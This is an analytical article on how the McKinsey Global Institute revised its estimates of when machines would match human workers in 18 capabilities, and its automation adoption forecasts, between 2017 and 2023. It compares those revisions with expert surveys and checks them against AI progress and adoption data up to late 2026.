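# How the McKinsey Global Institute revised its automation timelines between 2017 and 2023

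## Expert estimates of when machines would match people

In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the economics research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company, forecast when employers would have automated half of the time people currently spend working. In June 2023 it moved the midpoint between its fastest and slowest scenarios from about 2053 to 2045. Both forecasts start from estimates of when technology would do as well as the median worker, and as well as the best quarter of workers, in each of 18 capabilities, from understanding natural language to fine motor skill. MGI made these estimates for its 2017 report and revised some of them for its 2023 report. Both times it relied heavily on asking experts.

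### Where the years came from

In 2017, MGI surveyed and interviewed experts, but it also extrapolated trends in existing measures of machine performance and looked at patents and academic publications for signs of where research effort was going. Experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Extrapolation works only while the underlying methods keep improving at the same rate, and patents show that people are working on a problem but not that they are close to solving it. Because these sources fail in different ways, comparing them may reveal a mistake in one of them.

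The 2023 revision was a narrower exercise, in which MGI surveyed experts in generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images and code. The choice made sense because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, had made the old dates look wrong, and the people who built or studied such systems knew best what they could do. But they were also the people most likely to think well of them, and the report came out at a time of excitement about the technology. In a later explainer made up of 15 charts, McKinsey counts six major steps forward in generative AI in March 2023 alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting human-level AI, lists selection effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, because the researchers who answer may be more optimistic about the field than those who do not. A panel of specialists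 in one newly famous technology is more exposed to this problem than most expert panels.

Neither report discloses how many experts MGI asked, who they were or how it worded the questions. The missing wording may be the worst of these omissions, because wording can move answers of this kind by decades. The best evidence of this comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. It gives the definitions used and reports how the answers changed when the questions varied. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast of even odds by 2047. For those asked the same about every occupation, the even-odds year was 2116. An occupation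 is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but they are about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

A subtler change, in the form of the question, also had a large effect. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. MGI published years, so it may have asked for years, the form that drew earlier dates from AI Impacts' respondents, but nobody outside MGI can tell.

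If MGI consulted different people in 2017 and 2023, some of the change between its two lists comes from who answered. AI Impacts had the same problem when it expanded its survey from two publication venues to six between 2022 and 2023. It compared the groups and found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. Readers cannot make that comparison for MGI without names or numbers for the experts it consulted.

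### Eleven capabilities reopened, seven left alone

MGI reassessed only 11 of the 18 capabilities in 2023. It kept its earlier estimates for recognizing known patterns, optimization and planning, retrieving information, and the four physical capabilities, which are fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation and mobility. It probably left the physical four unchanged because a system that writes text and code does not obviously help a machine fold a shirt. But keeping an earlier date is also a forecast, and because MGI reassessed only the capabilities that generative AI might plausibly affect, it could not learn whether experts now expected earlier or later dates for the rest.

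The table gives the approximate years when machines would reach median human performance in the other 11 capabilities, as McKinsey's explainer describes them. These capabilities refer to business tasks employers need workers to do, so "creativity" here means the creativity an ordinary job requires.

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language understanding | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
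| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |
| Natural-language generation | no year given | no change | 0 |
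| Output articulation and understanding | no year given | no change | 0 |
| Sensory perception | no year given | no change | 0 |

These dates are read from a chart and could be off by a few years either way. The chart shows each estimate as a range, and McKinsey does not make clear whether the single year it gives marks the start, middle or end of that range. McKinsey also writes that the new dates are in some cases 40 years earlier than experts previously thought. No shift in the table exceeds 30 years, so the 40-year figure presumably refers to the higher standard of matching the best quarter of workers.

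The estimates are rough, but they show that the experts changed their minds about which abilities are hard for machines, as well as how soon machines would have them. No capability moved later, and eight moved earlier, by 16 years on average. The order of those eight also changed. In 2017, language understanding was expected last. By 2023, it was expected before all three social and emotional capabilities, and coordination with multiple agents had dropped from fourth to last.

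Several entries in the 2023 column are closer to assessments of existing machines than to predictions. The report was published in June 2023, and it dates creativity and logical reasoning to about 2023 and novel patterns to about 2020. Those assessments depend on how creative the experts thought the median worker was, so the wording of the question they answered would be especially useful to see here. The real forecasts in the column are the year for language understanding, which was then two years away, and the four dates between 2030 and 2035.

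After generative AI arrived, MGI's experts kept the 2017 estimate of when machines would match the median worker at language generation, even though fluent writing was what most people noticed about ChatGPT. The large shift in the language estimates was entirely in understanding what a person means.

### Language understanding and the 2017 early bound

MGI's 2023 report describes the same shift with quite different numbers. According to the report, the 2017 estimate of the earliest year in which technology might match the median worker at understanding language was 2027, and the new estimate is 2023, four years earlier. In McKinsey's chart description, the date moves thirty years, from about 2055 to about 2025.

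Both estimates are ranges, and the later dates moved much more than the earliest one. The 2017 range began in 2027 and ran for decades, with 2055 either inside it or at its end. The 2023 range began immediately and included 2025. The earliest date could move only four years before it reached the present, so quoting only the earliest dates makes a drastic revision look like a small correction.

MGI's early scenario sets every input to the fastest value MGI considers plausible, and its late scenario sets every input to the slowest, so 2027 was its estimate of the soonest this could happen. Both 2023 and 2025 are earlier than that, and by 2023 MGI's own experts thought it might already be happening. If 2025 is the end of the new range, the whole range falls before the old one. If 2025 is the middle and the range is symmetrical, the new range ends in 2027, where the old one began.

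An outcome near the early end of the range would have been a much smaller failure. People use a range to decide what to prepare for, and a ministry that had prepared for anything from 2027 onwards would have had no plan for 2023. MGI attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so there is no expected failure rate to show whether one breach among 11 capabilities is normal. The years for creativity and logical reasoning moved by 25 and 20 years, far enough that they may also have crossed their early bounds. Since the same language models prompted all three revisions, it makes more sense to count one large surprise than three independent misses.

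Both the 2023 estimates and the earlier ones they contradict are opinions. The experts of 2023 may have overestimated the machines, and only the systems' later performance can show whether they did.

MGI deserves credit for telling readers in 2017 which of its 18 dates to watch. Its model breaks occupations down into about 2,000 work activities. An activity becomes automatable once technology reaches the required level in every capability the activity uses, so the slowest capability sets the date. MGI identified language understanding as the main constraint, holding back 18 percent of activities in the early scenario and 40 percent in the late one. A reader of the 2017 report could therefore have worked out, in the first weeks of ChatGPT, that a machine that seemed to follow ordinary instructions was likely to upset the timetable. This also makes MGI's error more serious, since the date it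 missed was the one that mattered most.

### Narrower ranges after a surprise

The 2023 ranges are narrower than those of 2017, which MGI takes as a sign of greater confidence about when the capabilities will arrive. For language understanding, the gap between the earliest year and the year in McKinsey's chart fell from 28 years in the first estimate to two in the second, though these gaps are comparable only if the chart's year marks the same point in both ranges.

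For language, that is largely reasonable. Uncertainty about when an event will happen shrinks as the event approaches and disappears once people see it happen. An expert who spent the spring of 2023 using GPT-4 had evidence about machine understanding that nobody had in 2017.

It is harder to defend for capabilities that machines had not yet reached, such as social and emotional reasoning, expected at about 2033, or coordination with multiple agents, at about 2035. For these, the experts had learned only that the true date could fall outside a range carefully estimated by a respected institute. The natural response is to trust such ranges less and make the next ones wider, even while moving them earlier.

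Ranges can also narrow without experts learning anything new. If MGI's ranges record the spread of its experts' answers, a smaller or more like-minded panel will produce narrower ranges, and MGI had gone from a mixture of sources to specialists in one technology. Grace and colleagues warn against a related mistake in reading their own surveys. They explain that the confidence band around their 2023 forecast is narrower than the one around their 2022 forecast because the sample was larger. Their respondents had not converged and gave a wide range of predictions in both years.

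Those respondents offer a rough check on MGI's reading, since they answered within months of MGI's report. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. In the 2023 survey, those dates were 2027 and 2047. AI researchers expected the event sooner after ChatGPT than before it, but they were no surer of the timing in proportion to how far off they thought it was. The gap between the two dates fell from 31 years to 20, but measured from the year of each survey, the 50 percent date was a little over five times as far off as the 10 percent date in 2022 and six times as far off in 2023.

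MGI is probably right about what its experts thought, but that gives little reason to trust its dates for the 2030s more than the dates it published in 2017 deserved.

### What AI researchers expected over the same years

The AI Impacts surveys span almost the same period as MGI's two reports, so they also help to show whether MGI's experts were unusual. The surveys set a far higher bar, since respondents had to imagine unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while MGI's experts had only to imagine machines matching the median worker in one capability at a time. It therefore makes sense to compare how the two sets of estimates shifted over time, but not the years themselves.

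In 2016, experts gave even odds that machines would beat people at everything by 2061. In the summer of 2022, after six more years of research that included GPT-3, the combined forecast was 2060. By October 2023 it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The expected wait shortened even under the more cautious wording of the 2023 question, which put the event 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

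If MGI had polled a thousand AI researchers in 2017, it would probably have got late dates from them too, and a second poll in the summer of 2022 would have given it little reason to revise. That is a fair defence of MGI's 2017 dates, but it weakens the case for asking experts, because most of the change in their opinion came after the product that justified it.

The surveys differ from MGI on specific tasks and capabilities. AI Impacts also asks about concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Over the longer period from 2016, which is closer to MGI's interval, 15 of 18 tasks moved later and three moved earlier. In MGI's list for about the same years, eight capabilities moved earlier and none moved later. One possible explanation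 is that current impressions of AI affect estimates for broad labels like "creativity" or "logical reasoning" more than estimates for specific tasks. If so, some of the large shifts in MGI's table reflect how impressive generative AI seemed in early 2023.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over four occupations completely. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected this later than those in 2016 did for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople, but earlier for AI researchers. Surgery and driving depend heavily on the physical capabilities whose 2017 dates MGI kept unchanged. A new survey in 2023 might well have moved some of those dates later, partly offsetting the earlier dates for other capabilities.

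Newer surveys exist, but none gives results directly comparable with the earlier ones. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, polls a standing panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to score predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the panel's median date in the spring of 2026 was 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. On paper that is an easier target than AI Impacts' "every task", but the date is three years later than the one AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2023. The differences in panel and question could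 easily produce a gap of that size, so it isn't good evidence that opinion has become more cautious.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives better evidence of which way such panels tend to err. He scored forecasts by several groups, and his own published forecasts, against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. A reader who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have done well. Todd's scoring covers a short period of fast progress, which favors optimistic forecasts. Still, the experts of 2025 and 2026 were making the same kind of error as MGI's experts of 2017, even after the surprise of ChatGPT, which is some reason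 to think that the dates MGI set for the 2030s are more likely to be too late than too early.

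## How the new capability dates moved the adoption forecast

MGI first estimates technical automation potential, the share of working time that existing technology could automate in principle. It then models adoption, the share that employers have actually automated, which lags years behind. The new capability dates raised technical potential sharply. Some of them moved 20 or 30 years earlier, but the adoption dates moved forward by much less.

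### From half of working time to 60 or 70 percent

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, puts technical potential at 60 to 70 percent of employees' time, up from about half in 2017. It attributes the rise largely to better understanding of natural language, which a quarter of all working time requires. Elsewhere the report gives a figure of 40 percent, but that is a share of work activities, and the adoption forecast depends on hours. If language accounts for the whole rise of 10 to 20 points, then between two-fifths and four-fifths of the time that depends on it became automatable at once.

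The rise was very uneven across types of work, as three of the seven that MGI distinguishes show.

| Type of work | Earlier technical potential | With generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applying expertise | 24.5% | 58.5% |
| Managing and developing people | 15.5% | 49% |
| Predictable physical work | 72.5% | 73% |

MGI had considered management among the work safest from automation, but its estimate of management's automation potential more than tripled. The estimate for predictable physical work, such as running a machine on a production line, barely changed because MGI had kept its old dates for the physical capabilities.

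*Generative AI*, a set of McKinsey slides (Singh, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2023), breaks down the American figures by education. Before generative AI, MGI put technical potential at 28 percent for workers with a master's degree or doctorate and 54 percent for those without a high school diploma. The new figures are 57 and 63 percent, which narrows the gap from 26 points to six.

McKinsey's *Automatic for the people*, a short piece on the types of work, describes the comparison as potential with and without generative AI. But in the education chart, "without" means MGI's previous assessment, as Singh and colleagues explain in a note. If the same is true of the types of work, the difference includes everything that changed between the two assessments, such as any progress in other kinds of software, and not just the effect of generative AI. The new potential also relies on the same expert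 opinions as the capability dates, so if the experts overestimated how well machines understood language in 2023, the 60 to 70 percent is too high as well.

### Four stages between a capability and its use

In MGI's model, a work activity passes through four stages before machines do much of it.

It starts with technical feasibility, which has to wait for the slowest of the capabilities the activity uses.

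Somebody then has to build a product that does the job. A language model that can grade an essay still has to be turned into a system that a college can trust with its exams. In 2017, MGI allowed an average of one year for this solution development in its early scenario and nine years in its late one. Even a single activity may be automated gradually. The 2023 report gives the example of college teachers of English literature. Software might at first draft tests and evaluations for a teacher to edit, and later need far less editing.

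The third stage is cost. MGI compares the cost of automating work with what people earn for doing it, by occupation and country, and adoption begins when the machine costs no more than the worker. This delays automation in countries with lower wages, such as China, India and Mexico. It also protects some low-paid jobs in rich countries, such as picking delicate fruit, which is hard to automate in any case. Generative AI mostly affects better-paid work, where machines match the cost of workers sooner. The hours of work that became automatable in 2023 should therefore spend less time at this stage than the average hour.

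Finally, the solution has to spread through the economy. MGI models this with the Bass diffusion equation, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer goods:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

Here F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which that share grows. Since 1 − F(t) is the share who have not yet adopted, the left side is the rate of adoption among them. On the right, p represents adoption that does not depend on what others do, and qF(t) represents imitation, which increases as more adopt.

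Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 per year. At the start, holdouts adopt at a rate of 2 percent a year. Once half of the eventual adopters have adopted, the rest adopt at a rate of 22 percent a year. Total adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly because there is nobody to imitate, then speeds up, and flattens when few holdouts remain.

The time at which half have adopted is ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q), or a little over seven years with these numbers. MGI's own curves, which it based on how long earlier technologies took to spread, reach half adoption after five years in the early scenario and 16 in the late one. Stretching five years into 16 without changing the curve's shape means dividing both p and q by 3.2. In the late scenario, employers are therefore less than a third as quick to try new things and to copy each other as in the early one.

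### New technology, old speed of adoption

In 2023, MGI updated the inputs to the first two stages, the capability dates and the solution times, but left the cost assumptions and diffusion curves essentially unchanged. The revised forecast therefore mainly shows how much sooner machines would take over work if the technology arrived earlier but employers adopted it no faster than before.

One objection is that generative AI spreads faster than older technologies, because people can use ChatGPT in a browser, without the factory floor and installer that an industrial robot needs. McKinsey itself writes of the technology's "unexpectedly rapid adoption".

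MGI replies that adoption at scale takes time. Companies have to build a capability into a solution, the solution may cost more than the people it would replace, and even a profitable one spreads gradually. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the number of ChatGPT accounts as a measure of automated work, because asking a chatbot for a recipe automates none of the economy's working time and using it to polish work emails automates very little.

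This is a weak defense of the old diffusion curves, though. The model treats solution development and cost as separate stages, so only the last of the three reasons bears on diffusion, and it explains why there should be a delay but not why the delay should be as long as before. A tool that arrives through software employees already use might well spread at the fast end of the historical range or even faster. But hospitals, courts and schools may take as long to change their rules for a chatbot as they did for earlier software. MGI allows for this when it says that the pace will depend on decisions about investment, deployment and regulation, but it already used the same range of five to 16 years to cover those decisions before ChatGPT existed.

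The assumed adoption time matters most in the late scenario. If 50 percent adoption took eight years there instead of 16, every activity would reach that level eight years sooner. In the early scenario, even instant adoption would bring that point forward by only five years.

### "Roughly a decade"

MGI's headline forecast is the date by which half of current working time will be automated. MGI has published the 2017 version in two slightly different forms.

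| Forecast | Early | Midpoint | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 report: 2055, give or take 20 years | 2035 | 2055 | 2075 |
| 2017 forecast as the 2023 report restates it | 2035 | about 2053 | 2070 |
| 2023 report | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |

McKinsey describes the change as an acceleration of "roughly a decade". It is exactly ten years when measured from the original report's date of 2055, but eight when measured from the restated figures, which the 2023 report sets beside the new dates. By October 2023, Singh and colleagues were heading their slide with an acceleration of a decade, without the "roughly".

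On the restated dates, the early end of the range came forward by five years and the late end by ten, a difference the single figure also doesn't show. This narrowed the range from 35 years to 30. Most of the change in the midpoint therefore came from MGI dropping the slowest outcomes it had thought plausible in 2017.

In the slides, Singh and colleagues define midpoint adoption as the average of the early and late scenarios. The published years fit that definition, since 2052.5 is halfway between 2035 and 2070, and 2045 is halfway between 2030 and 2060. MGI attaches no probability to either end of the range, so these dates don't show how likely it thinks automation is to come before or after the midpoint. A midpoint of 2045 therefore doesn't mean even odds by 2045, unlike the 2047 date that Grace and colleagues got from AI researchers, which did represent even odds.

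Singh and colleagues still use the midpoint as a working forecast for the American job market. They expect overall demand for labor to grow by 5 percent between 2022 and 2030, while demand for office support falls by 18 percent and for customer service and sales by 13 percent. In that projection, automating a share of today's working time does not put the same share of people out of work. The 2023 report's midpoint scenario also provides a checkpoint before 2045, since about a quarter to a third of work activities could change within a decade.

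The two forecasts also cover slightly different work. According to a note in the slides, the 2017 scenarios use the mix of activities and occupations from 2016, and the new ones use the mix from 2021. (The 2023 report has the phrase "2023 work activities", presumably meaning current ones.) If companies had already automated some of the easy tasks in between, automating half of the remaining work would be harder, and on a constant mix of work the forecast would have moved earlier by more than eight years. The shift would be smaller than eight years if employment had moved toward jobs that are easier to automate. Five years is a short time for the makeup of the world's work to change, so the effect is probably small compared with a 30-year range.

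### One task, followed through the model

A simple example, not a calculation that MGI published, shows how the adoption dates depend on the capability dates. Suppose software could do all of a task, such as sorting customers' complaints by topic, once it understood language well enough. The year in which machines would do half of this task across the economy is the year they gain that capability, plus the time for solution development and the time to half adoption.

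| Scenario | With the 2017 capability date | With the 2023 capability date | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027 + 1 + 5 = 2033 | 2023 + 1 + 5 = 2029 | 4 |
| Late | 2055 + 9 + 16 = 2080 | 2025 + 9 + 16 = 2050 | 30 |

The calculations are simplified in several ways. The years 2055 and 2025 are read off the chart in McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, and the illustration treats them as the late ends of their ranges, which they may not be. Both columns use the 2017 solution times, although MGI updated these in 2023. The illustration also assumes that adoption starts as soon as the product is finished, as if the software were never more expensive than the worker. Waiting for the software's cost to fall would push the dates back, most of all in poorer countries.

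The late date for this one task moves by the full 30 years, but MGI's late date for half of all work moved by only ten, from 2070 to 2060.

Few tasks depend on language alone, so when language capability arrives sooner, another capability often becomes the limit. Suppose the task also requires coordination with multiple agents, which MGI's experts moved from about 2045 to about 2035. In 2017, language was the later of the two, so the late date was still 2080. In 2023, coordination is the later one, and the late date becomes 2035 + 9 + 16 = 2060. The late date therefore moves 20 years earlier, instead of the 30 it would move if the task required only language. It does not change for a task that was limited by a physical capability, such as fine motor skill.

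Three-quarters of working time goes to activities that don't require the kind of language understanding the experts reassessed, and the date for automating half of all work depends on every activity in the economy. Suppose that in the old late scenario employers were automating another one percent of all working time each year during the 2060s, so that adoption rose from 40 percent in 2060 to 50 percent in 2070. Even if generative AI automated an additional tenth of the world's work by 2060, it would bring the 50 percent date forward by only ten years. The pace is hypothetical, but if adoption were rising faster, the same amount of added work would move the date even less.

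Generative AI also appears to be a modest part of the total in MGI's productivity estimates. McKinsey expects all automation to add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast employers adopt it. This assumes that displaced workers move to work that is at least as productive. Generative AI accounts for 0.1 to 0.6 points of that, or about a fifth. Most of the automation in the 2023 scenarios still comes from other technologies, whose capability dates had moved less or not at all.

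The new capability dates moved the forecast for half of all work, even though technology could already do about half of it in 2017, because employers never adopt everything at once. With a technical potential of 50 percent, they would have to automate every automatable hour to reach the halfway mark. With a potential of 60 to 70 percent, they need to automate only 71 to 83 percent of those hours, and the rest can remain unautomated in the slowest firms and the countries with the lowest wages. A larger pool of automatable work makes the target easier to reach even if employers automate each piece of it at the old speed.

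That speed now accounts for most of the remaining wait. In the late scenario, the illustration puts 25 years between the arrival of a capability and half adoption, before any delay for cost. Even if the experts had decided in 2023 that machines could already match people at everything, a task that had just become feasible would not reach half adoption until 2048. In the early scenario it would reach half adoption in 2029, only a year before MGI's early date for half of all work, 2030. In this model, better AI can barely bring that date forward unless employers also build and adopt solutions faster than MGI's most optimistic assumptions allow.

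## What had happened by the end of 2026

By December 2026, some of the dates MGI projected in 2023 had passed, including those for logical reasoning (about 2023) and language understanding (about 2025). The dates for social and emotional skills were still four to seven years away, and the date for coordination with multiple agents was nine years away. Researchers had published many tests of the best models but few comparisons with the median worker, the standard MGI used.

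### Reasoning, social skill and teamwork

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which roughly means no fast method is likely to exist. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

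Hardly anyone could have produced this proof, so machines could by then solve reasoning problems far too difficult for the median worker. But MGI's experts were estimating when machines would reach the median level of reasoning in business tasks, where people often state the problem badly and no software can check the answer. Employers also need a system to be right nearly every time, and one published proof does not show how often the system fails. A proof from 2026 also cannot confirm that machines reached the median in 2023.

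MGI's experts expected machines to be capable of social and emotional reasoning in about 2033. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests, which ask, for example, how a person in a described situation probably feels or what the best response would be. The models averaged 81 percent correct, against 56 percent for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies. GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which were about as hard as the originals when people took them.

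This result is more relevant than the proof because an average test-taker is close to MGI's median. But the tests describe the situation in words, and at work somebody first has to notice it. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, November 2025), MGI's report on American work, still places most work that relies heavily on social and emotional skills beyond the reach of automation. Its examples are a teacher reading a student's expression and a salesperson sensing that a client is losing interest.

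In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The people it beat were well above the median at persuasion. This is good evidence that persuasion, one part of social and emotional output, arrived years before MGI's date of about 2031. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because persuasion has a single measurable goal, which a system may achieve through patience and a large stock of arguments. By contrast, a manager settling a quarrel between two employees has to keep the trust of both for years afterwards.

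Coordination may also be ahead of its projected date of about 2035. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The agents had to divide up a long argument and make the pieces fit. However, they shared one goal, and the proof checker could reject a bad piece at once. Colleagues, suppliers and customers often have different goals, and no program detects a misunderstanding between two departments.

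### From capabilities to whole jobs

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure whether AI agents can complete real paid freelance projects. Its 240 projects include work such as design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

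That is a very large rise in 13 months, but the best model still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. The standard is probably stricter than MGI's median, since clients choose freelancers for their skill. However, the projects are self-contained enough for a client to hand over as a set of files, so they leave out much of what makes office work difficult.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported testing six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the output by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to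 identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in anything meant to work unsupervised. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Epoch's researchers are a demanding comparison, so a model that falls short of their standard could still match the median office worker.

Results on tests of whole jobs can lag behind results on tests of single capabilities, even when both tests are accurate. If a project has five steps and a system gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finishes only 59 percent of projects without a mistake. MGI's model accounts for part of this by treating an activity as automatable only when machines have all the capabilities it requires. But the model estimates separately when machines will match median human performance in each capability,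 and a job also depends on how reliably a machine combines them.

Even if AI performs a job's best-known task well, the number of people doing the job may not fall. Yee and colleagues give the example of radiology, where American employment grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024 despite rapid advances in AI. The Mayo Clinic has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while deploying hundreds of AI models for image analysis. MGI counts hours spent on today's activities, so software could automate many of a radiologist's current hours even while radiology employment grows.

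### The driverless truck

In 2017, MGI held that machines already had the capabilities needed to drive a heavy truck. It estimated that the remaining step, building the product, would take from zero to just over seven years, which put the latest date in early 2024.

TuSimple, an American self-driving truck company, sent a truck about 80 miles on Arizona roads with nobody on board in December 2021, but did not turn the demonstration into a lasting service. Aurora, a competitor, began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though the software still did the driving. By October 2025, Aurora's trucks had covered more than 100,000 miles this way, less than a millionth of the distance American heavy trucks drive in a year.

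The commercial service is a better match for MGI's stage than the truck demonstration, because the stage is about developing a solution that employers can adopt. The demonstration fell within MGI's range of dates, but the service started about a year after the slowest date MGI thought plausible. Either building the product took longer than MGI allowed, or the capabilities were not yet sufficient in 2017. Driving on a clear day and driving through roadworks in heavy rain may need very different levels of the same capability.

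McKinsey's trucking specialists, who work separately from MGI, have also pushed back their forecast. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Autonomous Trucks Could Radically Transform U.S. Logistics Within a Decade* (2018), McKinsey expected trucks with no human on board in about eight years, or around the end of 2026. In *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation* (2024), McKinsey forecasts that driverless trucks will run only on highways between transfer hubs from 2027 to 2040, and will drive all the way between distribution centers from 2040. McKinsey expects the United States to adopt them fastest, with autonomous trucks making up 13 percent of heavy trucks on the road in 2035.

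Investors have become more interested in autonomous vehicles. Heavy Duty Trucking's *McKinsey Sees Momentum Building in Autonomous Trucking* (2026) describes money moving to them from electric vehicles. But investment reflects what people expect, and expectations for autonomous trucking have been high before.

MGI's 2017 date ranges were too late for language and too early for automated trucks. Errors in both directions suggest that the ranges were too narrow, though they may also have been too cautious about technology.

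### Using AI and automating work

Figures for AI use depend heavily on what the survey counts. Yee and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft survey in which about 75 percent of knowledge workers used AI tools in some form. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. Eurostat counts a company as a user whether it has rebuilt its accounts department around AI or only added a chatbot to its website.

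McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* reports answers about AI agents from a survey of 1,993 people in the summer of 2025. The highest figure for any department in any industry was 24 percent, for software engineering at technology companies. The respondents are not a representative sample of the world's firms, but technology is the industry one would expect to adopt agents first.

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) provides the best evidence on hours, from a nationally representative survey of American adults. Workers used generative AI for 5.7 percent of all work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. By their own estimates, it saved them time equal to 1.6 percent of all work hours.

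Only the time saved resembles what MGI forecasts, because someone who spends an hour revising a report with a chatbot has still worked for that hour. On these figures, an hour of use saved about 17 minutes. This is still an imperfect match for MGI's measure. It relies on workers' guesses, and it misses tasks that a company has fully automated, such as answering customers' routine questions, because no worker is left to report them. It also excludes robots and older kinds of software, which MGI counts. The current figure is probably higher, because the agents of 2026 are far better than those of August 2025.

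Still, the number gives a sense of scale. In MGI's early scenario, half of current working time is automated by 2030 across 47 countries that account for about 80 percent of the world's employment, according to McKinsey. To get from 1.6 percent in August 2025 to 50 percent at the end of 2030, the share would have to double about every 13 months. Between the two American surveys, hours of use grew at a rate that would double them every 19 months. Even if employers had automated 10 percent of working time by the end of 2026, much more than the survey suggests, they would need to automate another 10 percent of all working time across the 47 countries every year for four years.

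Companies' results so far don't suggest that pace. Yee and colleagues write that nearly 90 percent of companies say they have invested in AI, but fewer than 40 percent report measurable gains. They suspect that many companies apply AI to separate tasks without redesigning the work around it. They also note that only about one in five companies ran most of their applications in the cloud in 2023, well over a decade after the technology became widely available.

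The late scenario also looks doubtful. MGI's July 2023 report, *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues), gives a range of 3.7 to 55.3 percent for the share of American working hours automated by 2030. If the workers' estimates are about right, generative AI alone had reached almost half of the lower figure more than five years before 2030.

### What MGI has forecast since

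MGI has updated its model since 2023 but does not appear to have replaced the 2045 midpoint. Its later reports mostly forecast how much working time employers will have automated by 2030 in the United States or in ten large and medium-sized European economies.

Ellingrud and colleagues put the American midpoint at 29.5 percent, compared with 21.5 percent without generative AI. Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues (2024) extended the forecast to Europe in *A new future of work*. The November 2025 report used an updated model for the United States, and Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues (2026) did the same analysis for Europe in *Agents, robots, and us*.

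| Report | United States, midpoint for 2030 | Europe, midpoint for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellingrud and colleagues, July 2023 | 29.5% | not covered |
| Hazan and colleagues, May 2024 | 30% | 27% |
| Yee and colleagues, November 2025 | 27% | not covered |
| Johansson and colleagues, May 2026 | not covered | 25% in the text, 27% in a chart |

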